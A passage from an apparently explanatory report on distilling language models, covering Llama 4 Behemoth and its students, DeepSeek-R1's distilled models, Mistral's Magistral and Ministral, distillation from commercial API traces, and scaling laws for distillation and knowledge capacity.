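Scout's reported pre-training time is too short to include fresh Behemoth passes over all 40 trillion of Scout's training tokens. Those passes would have taken about 16 million GPU-hours by the estimate above, and Meta reported 5.0 million for Scout's pre-training. Either Meta trained Scout on reused targets, used Behemoth's outputs for only a small part of the data, or counted the teacher's compute elsewhere. Meta could also have used Behemoth after pre-training, by training Scout on its written answers. Meta's statement is good evidence that Scout was distilled from Behemoth, but it doesn't indicate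 how much of Scout's training involved Behemoth.

### Scores of the teacher and its students

Meta published Behemoth's scores with the announcement. The students' scores come from the model cards, except the Multilingual MMLU scores, which come from Meta's benchmark page. All scores are for versions trained to follow instructions. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | What it tests | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout | Maverick's retention ratio | Scout's retention ratio |
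|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | Academic subjects, many languages | 85.8 | 84.6 | Not given | 99% | – |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 82.2 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 98% | 90% |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | 76.1 | 73.4 | 69.4 | 96% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.7 | 69.8 | 57.2 | 95% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 49.4 | 43.4 | 32.8 | 88% | 66% |

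Maverick scored within four points of Behemoth on every benchmark except programming, where it was six points behind. Scout was much further behind on science and programming. Scout's GPQA Diamond score was 78% of Behemoth's, but this ratio is inflated because guessing alone would earn 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from each model's score lowers Scout's ratio to 66% and puts Maverick's at 92%.

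Maverick and Scout use the same amount of compute per token, and Meta trained Scout on nearly twice as many tokens. Maverick still scored 12.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond, probably in part because it has almost four times as many parameters to store what it learns. But Meta may also have distilled Maverick more heavily, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

Meta's comparison includes no test of factual recall, the ability on which Gemma 3 27B was furthest behind Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, Behemoth scored 95.0 on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Meta's tables have no MATH-500 score for either student. Meta also advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, but that rating was for an experimental chat version, so it is poor evidence about the model people can download.

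Independent tests were less favorable to the students. Vals AI (2025), an evaluation company, ranked Maverick fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose questions are public. On TaxEval, one of its private tests, Maverick came 28th of 34 and Scout 32nd. A model can do better on public tests because its developer tuned it for them or because the questions leaked into its training data. Nobody outside Meta could run TaxEval on Behemoth. The ratios above are about right if Behemoth would have done as badly as Maverick, but they overstate what Maverick acquired if Behemoth would have done well.

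### Why the share of the gap is unknown

The retention ratios do not measure Behemoth's contribution, and Meta published no scores for a Maverick trained without a teacher. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation, so it presumably trained some model without a teacher for comparison.

Without a score for an undistilled Maverick, it is unclear how much distillation narrowed the gap with Behemoth. If an undistilled Maverick would have scored 60 on GPQA Diamond, distillation closed 9.8 points of a 13.7-point gap, or 72%. If it would have scored 68, distillation closed 1.8 points of a 5.7-point gap, or 32%. Maverick's retention ratio is 95% in both cases.

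Scout cannot stand in for an undistilled Maverick, because it is much smaller and Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for it too. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's earlier flagship, has about as many parameters as Maverick, but it uses all of them for every token, cannot process images and was trained on fewer tokens. It is also a generation older, and methods change quickly between generations. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta's Muse Spark matched Maverick a year later with less than a tenth of the training compute.

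Comparing Maverick with the older flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, hints at when Maverick improved. Codistillation happened during pre-training, so its effects should already be visible before instruction training. At that stage, Maverick led by only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 62.9 to 61.6, and after post-training it led by 7.1. But on MATH, Maverick was already 7.7 points ahead before post-training. Even the small MMLU-Pro lead is impressive for a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token rather than 405 billion, though the mixture-of-experts design and extra data could explain much of that.

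### A teacher still in training

Meta was still training Behemoth when it released the students, so the version of Behemoth in the table is later than most or all of the versions that taught Maverick. That version had also been through post-training, for which Meta discarded 95% of its fine-tuning examples and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on hard problems. Meta credited this with significant improvements in reasoning and coding.

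Maverick could not have acquired those improvements from targets Meta collected during pre-training, which may be one reason programming has the lowest ratio. The inference is weak, though, because Maverick went through its own reinforcement learning and could have picked up similar skills there.

Meta described no distillation in Llama 4's post-training, but it did use the teacher at that stage for Muse Glimmer. It fine-tuned the student on successful solutions from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning runs, then had Muse Spark score text the student wrote. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that this worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of that size. A Maverick trained this way might have kept more of Behemoth's programming ability.

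The ratios are also provisional because Behemoth had not finished training. More training could have raised its scores, which would have lowered Maverick's ratios. A high ratio also does not necessarily mean that the student learned much from its teacher. Behemoth used 17 times as much computing per token as Maverick but led it by only 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, and that small gap may reflect Behemoth's disappointing performance as much as Maverick's success.

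Meta eventually abandoned Behemoth. The next model it published that had been distilled from a private teacher was Muse Glimmer, released on August 10, 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). At the time, the teacher was available only through Meta's API (Raschka, *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*). In October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, a close relative of that teacher, so outsiders can now test it beside the student.

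## DeepSeek-R1 and other students taught with written reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models it had distilled from R1. Anyone can download R1, so it is not a withheld teacher, but outsiders can test it alongside its students, which they cannot do with Behemoth. The students learned only from written outputs, which API customers of a withheld model can also obtain.

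### How DeepSeek made the 800,000 samples

R1 writes a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek built it from a general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, mostly by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made its teaching material partway through that process:

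1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran a first round of reinforcement learning.
2. The resulting checkpoint, an intermediate version of R1, wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems.
3. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. Fixed rules were enough to check some answers, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with a reference answer.
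4. It threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 samples remained.
5. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, many of them from V3's own training data.

| Domain | Samples | Average length in tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
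| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The whole dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, more than nine-tenths of them mathematics and code. Creating it took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 142,000 for the rest of the training that turned V3-Base into R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from other companies on these samples, going through the set two or three times. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. Each token of the samples served as a hard target. DeepSeek left out reinforcement learning to show the effect of distillation by itself. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding reinforcement learning brought "significant further gains", so these students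 could score higher than the published results.

### What the six students kept

The table gives each student's score, with its retention ratio against R1 in parentheses. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500 is an easier set of 500. Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates entrants much as chess federations do.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
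|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 1481 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 1189 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 954 |

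The share of R1's score that a student keeps falls slowly from 70 billion parameters to 14 billion, and quickly below that. How far it falls depends on the test. The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but 36% on AIME. MATH-500 is easy enough that V3, which DeepSeek classes as a non-reasoning model, already scored 90.2. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student keeps 47%, or 19% after correcting for guessing, compared with 86% for the 70B student after the same correction.

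R1's Codeforces rating is 338 points higher than the 32B student's, which means R1 would beat it about seven times in eight. A ratio of the two ratings would mean little because the scale has no natural zero.

Small students do much better when they can try many times. DeepSeek also sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and used a vote to pick the most common one. This raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7% and the 7B student's from 55.5% to 83.3%. With voting, the student solved 25 problems and R1 solved 26. If the answers are of similar length, 64 runs of the 7B model take about twelve times as much computation as one run of R1, but the 7B model fits on hardware that many people own. Voting needs short answers that can be compared, so it helps far more with competition problems than with an essay or a design.

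Comparing the students with the finished R1 slightly understates how well they learned, because an earlier checkpoint generated their training data. That checkpoint appears to be the one DeepSeek calls Dev2, which scored 74.0 on AIME and 1687 on Codeforces. The 32B student roughly matched it on both, with 72.6 and 1691, but scored lower on GPQA Diamond, with 62.1 to Dev2's 70.7.

DeepSeek also trained its own 671-billion-parameter V3-Base on the same samples as the next step towards R1, which in effect made it a seventh student. It scored 78.1 on AIME and 71.2 on GPQA Diamond. The 32B student trails it by 5.5 points on AIME, which is less than two problems, and by 9.1 on GPQA Diamond. Much of the difference probably comes from what each model learned in pre-training, since only about 10,000 of the samples dealt with science.

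These tests measure only reasoning. DeepSeek gave R1's score on the factual test SimpleQA (30.1) but none for the students, so it is unclear whether they fall as far behind on facts as Gemma 3 did. The older tests may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this misses paraphrases, and it had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta had used in pre-training.

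### The same 32B model with and without a teacher

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason this well through reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student, on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers.

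| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

The distilled model scored higher than the undistilled one on every test. Both started from the same base model, so the share of the gap closed has a proper baseline here, which neither Google nor Meta supplied for its released models. The baseline is also demanding because the undistilled model had itself been heavily trained. That model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size.

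Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A teacher's trace shows the student a complete solution to such a problem, even one the student could not have found itself, which helps to explain the result.

DeepSeek had the most trouble with still smaller models. In its early reinforcement learning experiments, a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, so its training data should have contained no reasoning traces from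 such models.

Small models can therefore learn some of this reasoning without a teacher. DeepSeek concluded that doing so takes enormous computing power and may still produce weaker models than distillation does. The experiment supports that conclusion for one base model and one training recipe, and Mistral later got a different result with another.

### How much the base models could already do

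Distillation may partly bring out abilities that the base model already had. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even an "undistilled" base model may have learned indirectly from stronger ones. Qwen's and Llama's training data may also have included such answers.

One way to test the objection is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Researchers call the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but the chance that at least one of 128 independent tries succeeds is

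1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

A high pass@128 therefore reveals abilities that an ordinary score hides.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to base models and to versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On one benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to check for lucky guesses. Of 25 hard school math problems it solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve.

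The same researchers got a different result for distillation. R1's 7B student stayed well ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however many attempts each had. Training on R1's samples had therefore widened the range of problems the student could solve, as well as making it more consistent. This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, though it comes from one pair of models.

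Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found that distillation reliably raises accuracy but extends what a model is capable of only when it brings in new knowledge. When they distilled only reasoning patterns, without new knowledge, the student improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones, much as it would under reinforcement learning. The broader capability of R1's 7B student may therefore come more from the mathematics in the traces than from R1's checking and backtracking.

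Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to solve new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which it did, after longer and more carefully controlled training. If those studies are right, a small model trained without a teacher may get further than DeepSeek's 32B experiment suggests.

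A student that is usually right on the first try gives its users something they could not easily get from the base model, even if the ability was latent there. A base model that is right once in 50 tries is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer, and many real tasks have no quick way to check.

### Later students of R1

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and distilled the new version, R1-0528, into Qwen3 8B Base. LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's claim that the student matched the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size, on AIME 2024. The teacher's scores in the table come from DeepSeek, and the other two columns come from AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1*. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's finished version of the same base model.

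| Test | Qwen3-8B | 8B student | R1-0528 | Retention ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 94% | 65% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 87.5 | 87% | 45% |

On GPQA Diamond, R1-0528's 8B student scored 61.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 62.0, so training on R1-0528's reasoning did not improve on Alibaba's own training there. On AIME 2024, the student reached 94% of its teacher's score, while the earlier 8B student, built on Llama, reached 63% of its teacher's. But most of that improvement came from the newer base model rather than the new teacher, since Qwen3-8B already scored 76.0 without training on R1's reasoning.

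The gains in mathematics may be smaller than they look. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports an Artificial Analysis score of 63.7 for the student on AIME 2025, more than 12 points below the score in the table. This gap makes the 45% figure unreliable, but it does not show that the student is worse than Qwen3-8B, because evaluators can differ in how long they let a model write and in how they read its answers.

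R1's open release also let others use it to train their own models. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B learned from 30 million examples produced with R1-0528, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). Developers have also built on R1's students, for example by training the 14B student further with reinforcement learning to make DeepCoder-14B, an open programming model.

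### Magistral Small and its withheld teacher

The French company Mistral supplied a case with a withheld teacher in June 2025. It published the weights of Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, and kept those of Magistral Medium, which had taught it. The company's report, *Magistral* (2025), describes how it trained both:

1. Mistral trained Medium by reinforcement learning alone, starting from its general model Mistral Medium 3 and using no traces from other reasoning models.
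2. It collected correct solutions that Medium had written during this training, leaving out the short ones from the early steps and favouring harder problems.
3. Medium also answered a large and varied set of public prompts, and Mistral filtered the results.
4. Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Small 3 on these traces, mixed with 10% ordinary instruction data.
5. It then gave the student reinforcement learning of its own.

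Mistral also tested the student without step 5 and trained another copy of Mistral Small 3 by reinforcement learning without any traces. The last column uses that copy as the undistilled model.

| Test | Traces alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both (Magistral Small) | Magistral Medium | Small's retention ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 96% | 63% |
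| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 97% | 84% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 94% | 72% |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 96% | Below 0% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 102% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 71% | 10% |

Magistral Small scores at least 94% as high as its withheld teacher, Magistral Medium, on every test except Humanity's Last Exam, but the teacher's reasoning traces contributed much less than that. Without the traces, reinforcement learning brought the same model to between 78% and 97% of Medium's score on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. Adding them closed most of the remaining gap in mathematics competitions and programming, but almost none of it on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and made almost no difference on GPQA. MATH-500 had no gap to close, because the model trained without traces already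 beat the teacher.

The measured benefit of the traces depends heavily on the baseline. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24B model scored 32.2 on AIME 2024 before any reasoning training. The traces alone closed 80% of the gap between that score and Medium's, but none of the gap between Medium and a copy of the 24B model trained by reinforcement learning. Someone who lacks the skill or computing power for large-scale reinforcement learning therefore gains the whole 80%, while a well-equipped laboratory gains little from the traces until it combines them with its own training.

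The trace-trained model's AIME 2024 score is probably a little high, because Mistral picked the version that did best on that test. Mistral did not use AIME 2025 to pick the version, and there training on traces alone beat reinforcement learning alone by 3.7 points.

Mistral said its findings contradicted DeepSeek's. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's distilled model had beaten the one trained by reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME 2024, while Mistral's distilled and reinforcement learning versions tied at 24 billion. The difference in teachers is probably not the main reason, because the checkpoint that wrote R1's samples and Magistral Medium had almost the same AIME score, 74.0 and 73.6. The training recipes differed more. Mistral removed a penalty, kept by DeepSeek, that holds a model close to its earlier behaviour, and it let the probability of unlikely tokens grow faster.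 It also cut 699,000 math problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Its student began as an instruction-tuned model, while DeepSeek's began as a plain base model. Since nobody varied these factors one at a time, it is unclear which mattered most. But Mistral's 24B model reached 65.8 without a teacher, which shows that models of about that size can score higher than the 47.0 DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning.

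R1's reasoning traces helped train even a large model. Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million solutions that R1 had written, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched R1 in mathematics and code. Mistral did not train Magistral Medium on R1's solutions.

### Students reported in 2026

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral's next small models, which are open and have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In pre-training, they learned from the logits of Mistral Small 3.1, an open model. The versions that follow instructions also trained on the logits of Mistral Medium 3, the larger model behind Magistral Medium. Mistral found that a stronger teacher did not help in pre-training but did help afterwards.

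Mistral trained the reasoning versions of Ministral on written traces, the same method used for R1's students. This worked badly for the 3B model, which became wordy and repetitive and sometimes never finished its answer. Mistral fixed much of the problem by training it on the logits of Magistral Small 1.2, a later release of Magistral Small. Some of what Magistral Medium taught Magistral Small, its first student, may have reached the 3B model this way, though the 3B model is an eighth the size. The result suggests that very small students benefit from learning from a teacher's logits when text alone is too hard to imitate, but API customers usually can't get those logits.

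Outsiders who see only the text that commercial models produce can still distill a lot from them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning from three such models and, for comparison, on questions and final answers alone.

| Training material | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (competition math) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
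| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The traces helped enormously on school math but only a little on competition problems, where answers alone had already produced most of the gain. As with the Gemma 3 student trained on such problems, part of the jump on GSM8K may come from practice in setting out a solution, since the untrained model scored near zero. Students trained on summaries of the reasoning instead of full traces also improved, but by less. A developer that shows customers only a summary therefore makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

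## What scaling laws predict about student and teacher

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's loss on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. The loss is the hard-target loss averaged over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Adding parameters or training text reduces the loss, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Similar laws for distillation let outsiders estimate how much a student could gain from a teacher they cannot run.

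### The distillation scaling law

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple fitted the first scaling law for distillation. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from soft targets, at a temperature of 1, as in Gemma 2.

Their law builds on an ordinary scaling law for models trained without a teacher:

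L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The exponent α is unrelated to the weight α in the distillation loss. The fitted constants are E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. With these constants, the predicted loss of a 1B model is 2.37 after 20 billion tokens and 2.13 after 2 trillion. With unlimited text, its loss would approach 2.08, the limit set by its size.

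The formula for a distilled student is longer:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S, L_T | Losses of the student and the teacher | – |
| N_S, D_S | The student's parameters and training tokens | – |
| L̃_S | The loss the same student would reach without a teacher | From the first formula |
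| c₀, c₁ | How the teacher's loss affects the student's ability to imitate it | 2.549, 522.6 |
| d₁ | The ratio of L_T to L̃_S around which that effect changes | 1.315 |
| f₁ | How gradual the change is | 0.090 |
| A′, α′ | The effect of the student's size | 2243, 0.321 |
| B′, β′ | The effect of the student's data | 24181, 0.637 |
| γ′ | The exponent on size and data together | 0.764 |

Everything after the first L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because, in the experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

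As an example, take a 1B student trained on 20 billion tokens with a teacher whose loss is 2.1:

1. Without a teacher, the student would reach L̃_S = 1.220 + (0.714 + 0.661)^0.452 = 2.37.
2. The first factor is 2.1^(−2.549) = 0.151.
3. The bracket is [1 + (2.1 / (1.315 × 2.37))^11.1]^(−47.0) = 0.566.
4. The factor for size and data is (2.896 + 0.007)^0.764 = 2.257.
5. The student's loss is 2.1 + 0.151 × 0.566 × 2.257 = 2.29.

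A 1B model trained without distillation would need about 48 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.29, so distilling from this teacher helps more than doubling the training data would.

The next table repeats the calculation for other teachers, and for a student trained on 2 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for Gemma 3 1B. The second column gives the size of an ordinary model with the teacher's loss, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter.

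| Teacher's loss | Ordinary model with that loss | Student after 20 billion tokens | Student after 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 2.37 | 2.13 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion parameters | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 2.1 | 4 billion | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| 2.0 | 8 billion | 2.28 | 2.13 |
| 1.7 | 100 billion | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 trillion | 2.29 | 2.27 |

When training is short, a teacher of Behemoth's size helps the student no more than a 4B teacher does. When training is long, even the best teacher barely improves the student, because the student is already close to the limit set by its size, and the strongest teachers make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues concluded that distillation cannot beat ordinary training when both methods have enough data or computing power.

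The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%, or 0.02 here, so smaller differences in the table mean little. The largest model in the experiments would have a loss of about 1.9, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The whole 2-trillion-token column is also an extrapolation. Google evidently found distillation worthwhile for Gemma 3 1B despite its long training.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

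The capacity gap is the rise in the student's loss as the teacher becomes very strong. Busbridge and colleagues also observed it directly. As teachers improved, students matched the teachers' probabilities less closely, until the mismatch outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

They proved that the effect occurs in a simplified mathematical setting. In an invented example of that setting, the right answer is a sum of four patterns, each with a weight of 2, and the student can represent only the first two. The squares of any model's weights must add up to 9 or less.

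- A teacher limited to the first two patterns gives each its correct weight of 2, and the student copies them.
- A teacher with all four patterns cannot give each a weight of 2, because the squares would add up to 16. Its best choice is 1.5 for each. The student copies 1.5 for the two patterns it can represent.

Error here is the square root of the summed squared differences from the right weights. The four-pattern teacher has an error of 1.00 and the two-pattern teacher 2.83. But the student's error rises from 2.83 to 2.92 when it switches to the four-pattern teacher, because that teacher's weights are less accurate on the part the student can learn, even though they are more accurate overall.

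In an experiment with small networks on an artificial puzzle, Busbridge and colleagues found that widening the teacher first helped a medium-sized student and then harmed it. Training a wide teacher on more data had a similar effect. The student's performance therefore depends on how much better the teacher has learned the task than the student can, not only on the teacher's size.

Evidence from other language models supports the capacity gap but complicates the law. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers and used each to teach a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens. For some of those teachers, the table gives the student's average improvement on 15 benchmarks over the same student trained without a teacher.

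| Teacher's training tokens | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 80 billion | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 300 billion | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The 8B teacher was most useful after relatively little training, while the 1.7B teacher became more useful the longer it trained. On text like the training data, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement whatever the teacher's size, especially when the soft targets had most of the weight. This agrees with the Apple law. But on other kinds of text and on benchmarks, smaller teachers with higher losses often improved the student more.

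The reversal can also be small. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.4B student with teachers of up to 3.9B. The student's loss, measured in bits per byte of text, was 0.896 without a teacher, 0.871 with the best teachers and 0.873 with the largest. The largest teacher therefore gave more than nine-tenths of the improvement that the best teachers gave. Changing how the student computes removed the reversal.

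In Google's comparison for Gemma 3, the large teacher did better in long runs, whereas in the table of predicted losses, longer training favours a weaker teacher. Google's experiment is the better evidence here because it measured long runs directly. Together, these pre-training results suggest that a flagship may be no better than a medium-sized teacher for a small student. In the experiments of Lu and Liu and of Huang and colleagues, even the strongest teachers were better than none. But the Apple law predicts that after 2 trillion tokens, a teacher of Behemoth's size would leave a 1B student worse off than no teacher.

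### The computing cost of using a flagship

Distillation can require less additional computing if the developer has already trained the flagship. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training at equal total compute, counting the teacher's compute in four ways. The second column below applies the same accounting to Maverick and Behemoth, using the earlier rule of thumb for operations per active parameter and assuming that Meta trained Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens. The last column gives the general result for the Apple models.

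| Costs counted | Operations for Maverick | Better method at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Student's training and teacher's forward passes | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Distillation, up to a threshold |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Ordinary training |
| All three | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Ordinary training |

Beyond the threshold, ordinary training matches distillation. The threshold is higher for larger students, which take longer to reach the limit set by their size.

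Maverick's total compute is about 30 times what its own training used. Training a teacher of that size makes sense only if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers, or will teach several students. A company with a flagship can often meet both conditions.

The teacher's forward passes can still cancel the saving in computation. In the example of the 1B student, the 4B teacher cuts the training text from 48 billion tokens to 20 billion, but running the teacher on those 20 billion tokens uses up all the computation saved. A 100B teacher would save more text, since an undistilled student would need about 82 billion tokens to match the distilled one. But distillation would take about eight times as much computation as training the undistilled student on those 82 billion tokens.

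When the developer must spend extra compute on the teacher's forward passes, the scaling law favours a smaller teacher trained on far more text than usual, which performs well and takes little compute to run. A flagship is a compute-efficient teacher mainly when its passes need no extra compute, as when Meta reused passes from Behemoth's own training. A developer can also store the teacher's logits once and train a whole family of students on them. An outsider without access to a flagship's logits can do neither.

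### How many facts fit in a student

A student's size also limits how many facts it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit by training models on biographies of invented people, which let the researchers calculate exactly how much information the text contained. After enough training, the models stored about two bits per parameter. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The invented birth dates had 67,200 possible values, so storing one took about 16 bits, or eight parameters.

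Models stored two bits of knowledge per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. At 100 appearances, mixing in seven tokens of useless text for each useful one cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Compressing the trained weights to eight bits each did no harm, but compressing them to four bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

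Later work raised the estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites about 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues (2025) and gives a range of two to four. The table applies these rates to a student the size of Gemma 3 27B and a teacher roughly the size of Behemoth. The last row is a long extrapolation of the Apple law for ordinary training.

| | 27 billion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
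|---|---|---|
| Facts at 2 bits per parameter | 54 billion bits | 4 trillion bits |
| Facts at 3.6 bits per parameter | 97 billion bits | 7.2 trillion bits |
| Facts at 0.7 bits, after four-bit compression | 19 billion bits | 1.4 trillion bits |
| Lowest possible loss | 1.69 | 1.43 |

If both models store the same amount per parameter, the larger one can hold about 74 times as many facts. Behemoth's mixture-of-experts design might reduce that ratio to 57, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. In either case, the student has room for less than 2% of what the teacher could store. The experiments did not include distillation, but distillation changes the training target and does not change the number of parameters.

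A model's factual knowledge is limited by more than its storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 27B model could in theory hold nearly four times that, yet Gemma 3 27B scored only 10.0 on SimpleQA. Many of the rarer facts probably appeared too seldom in training for the model to store them well, and its parameters also have to support grammar, reasoning and code.

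Tests of real models show the same dependence on size. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did.

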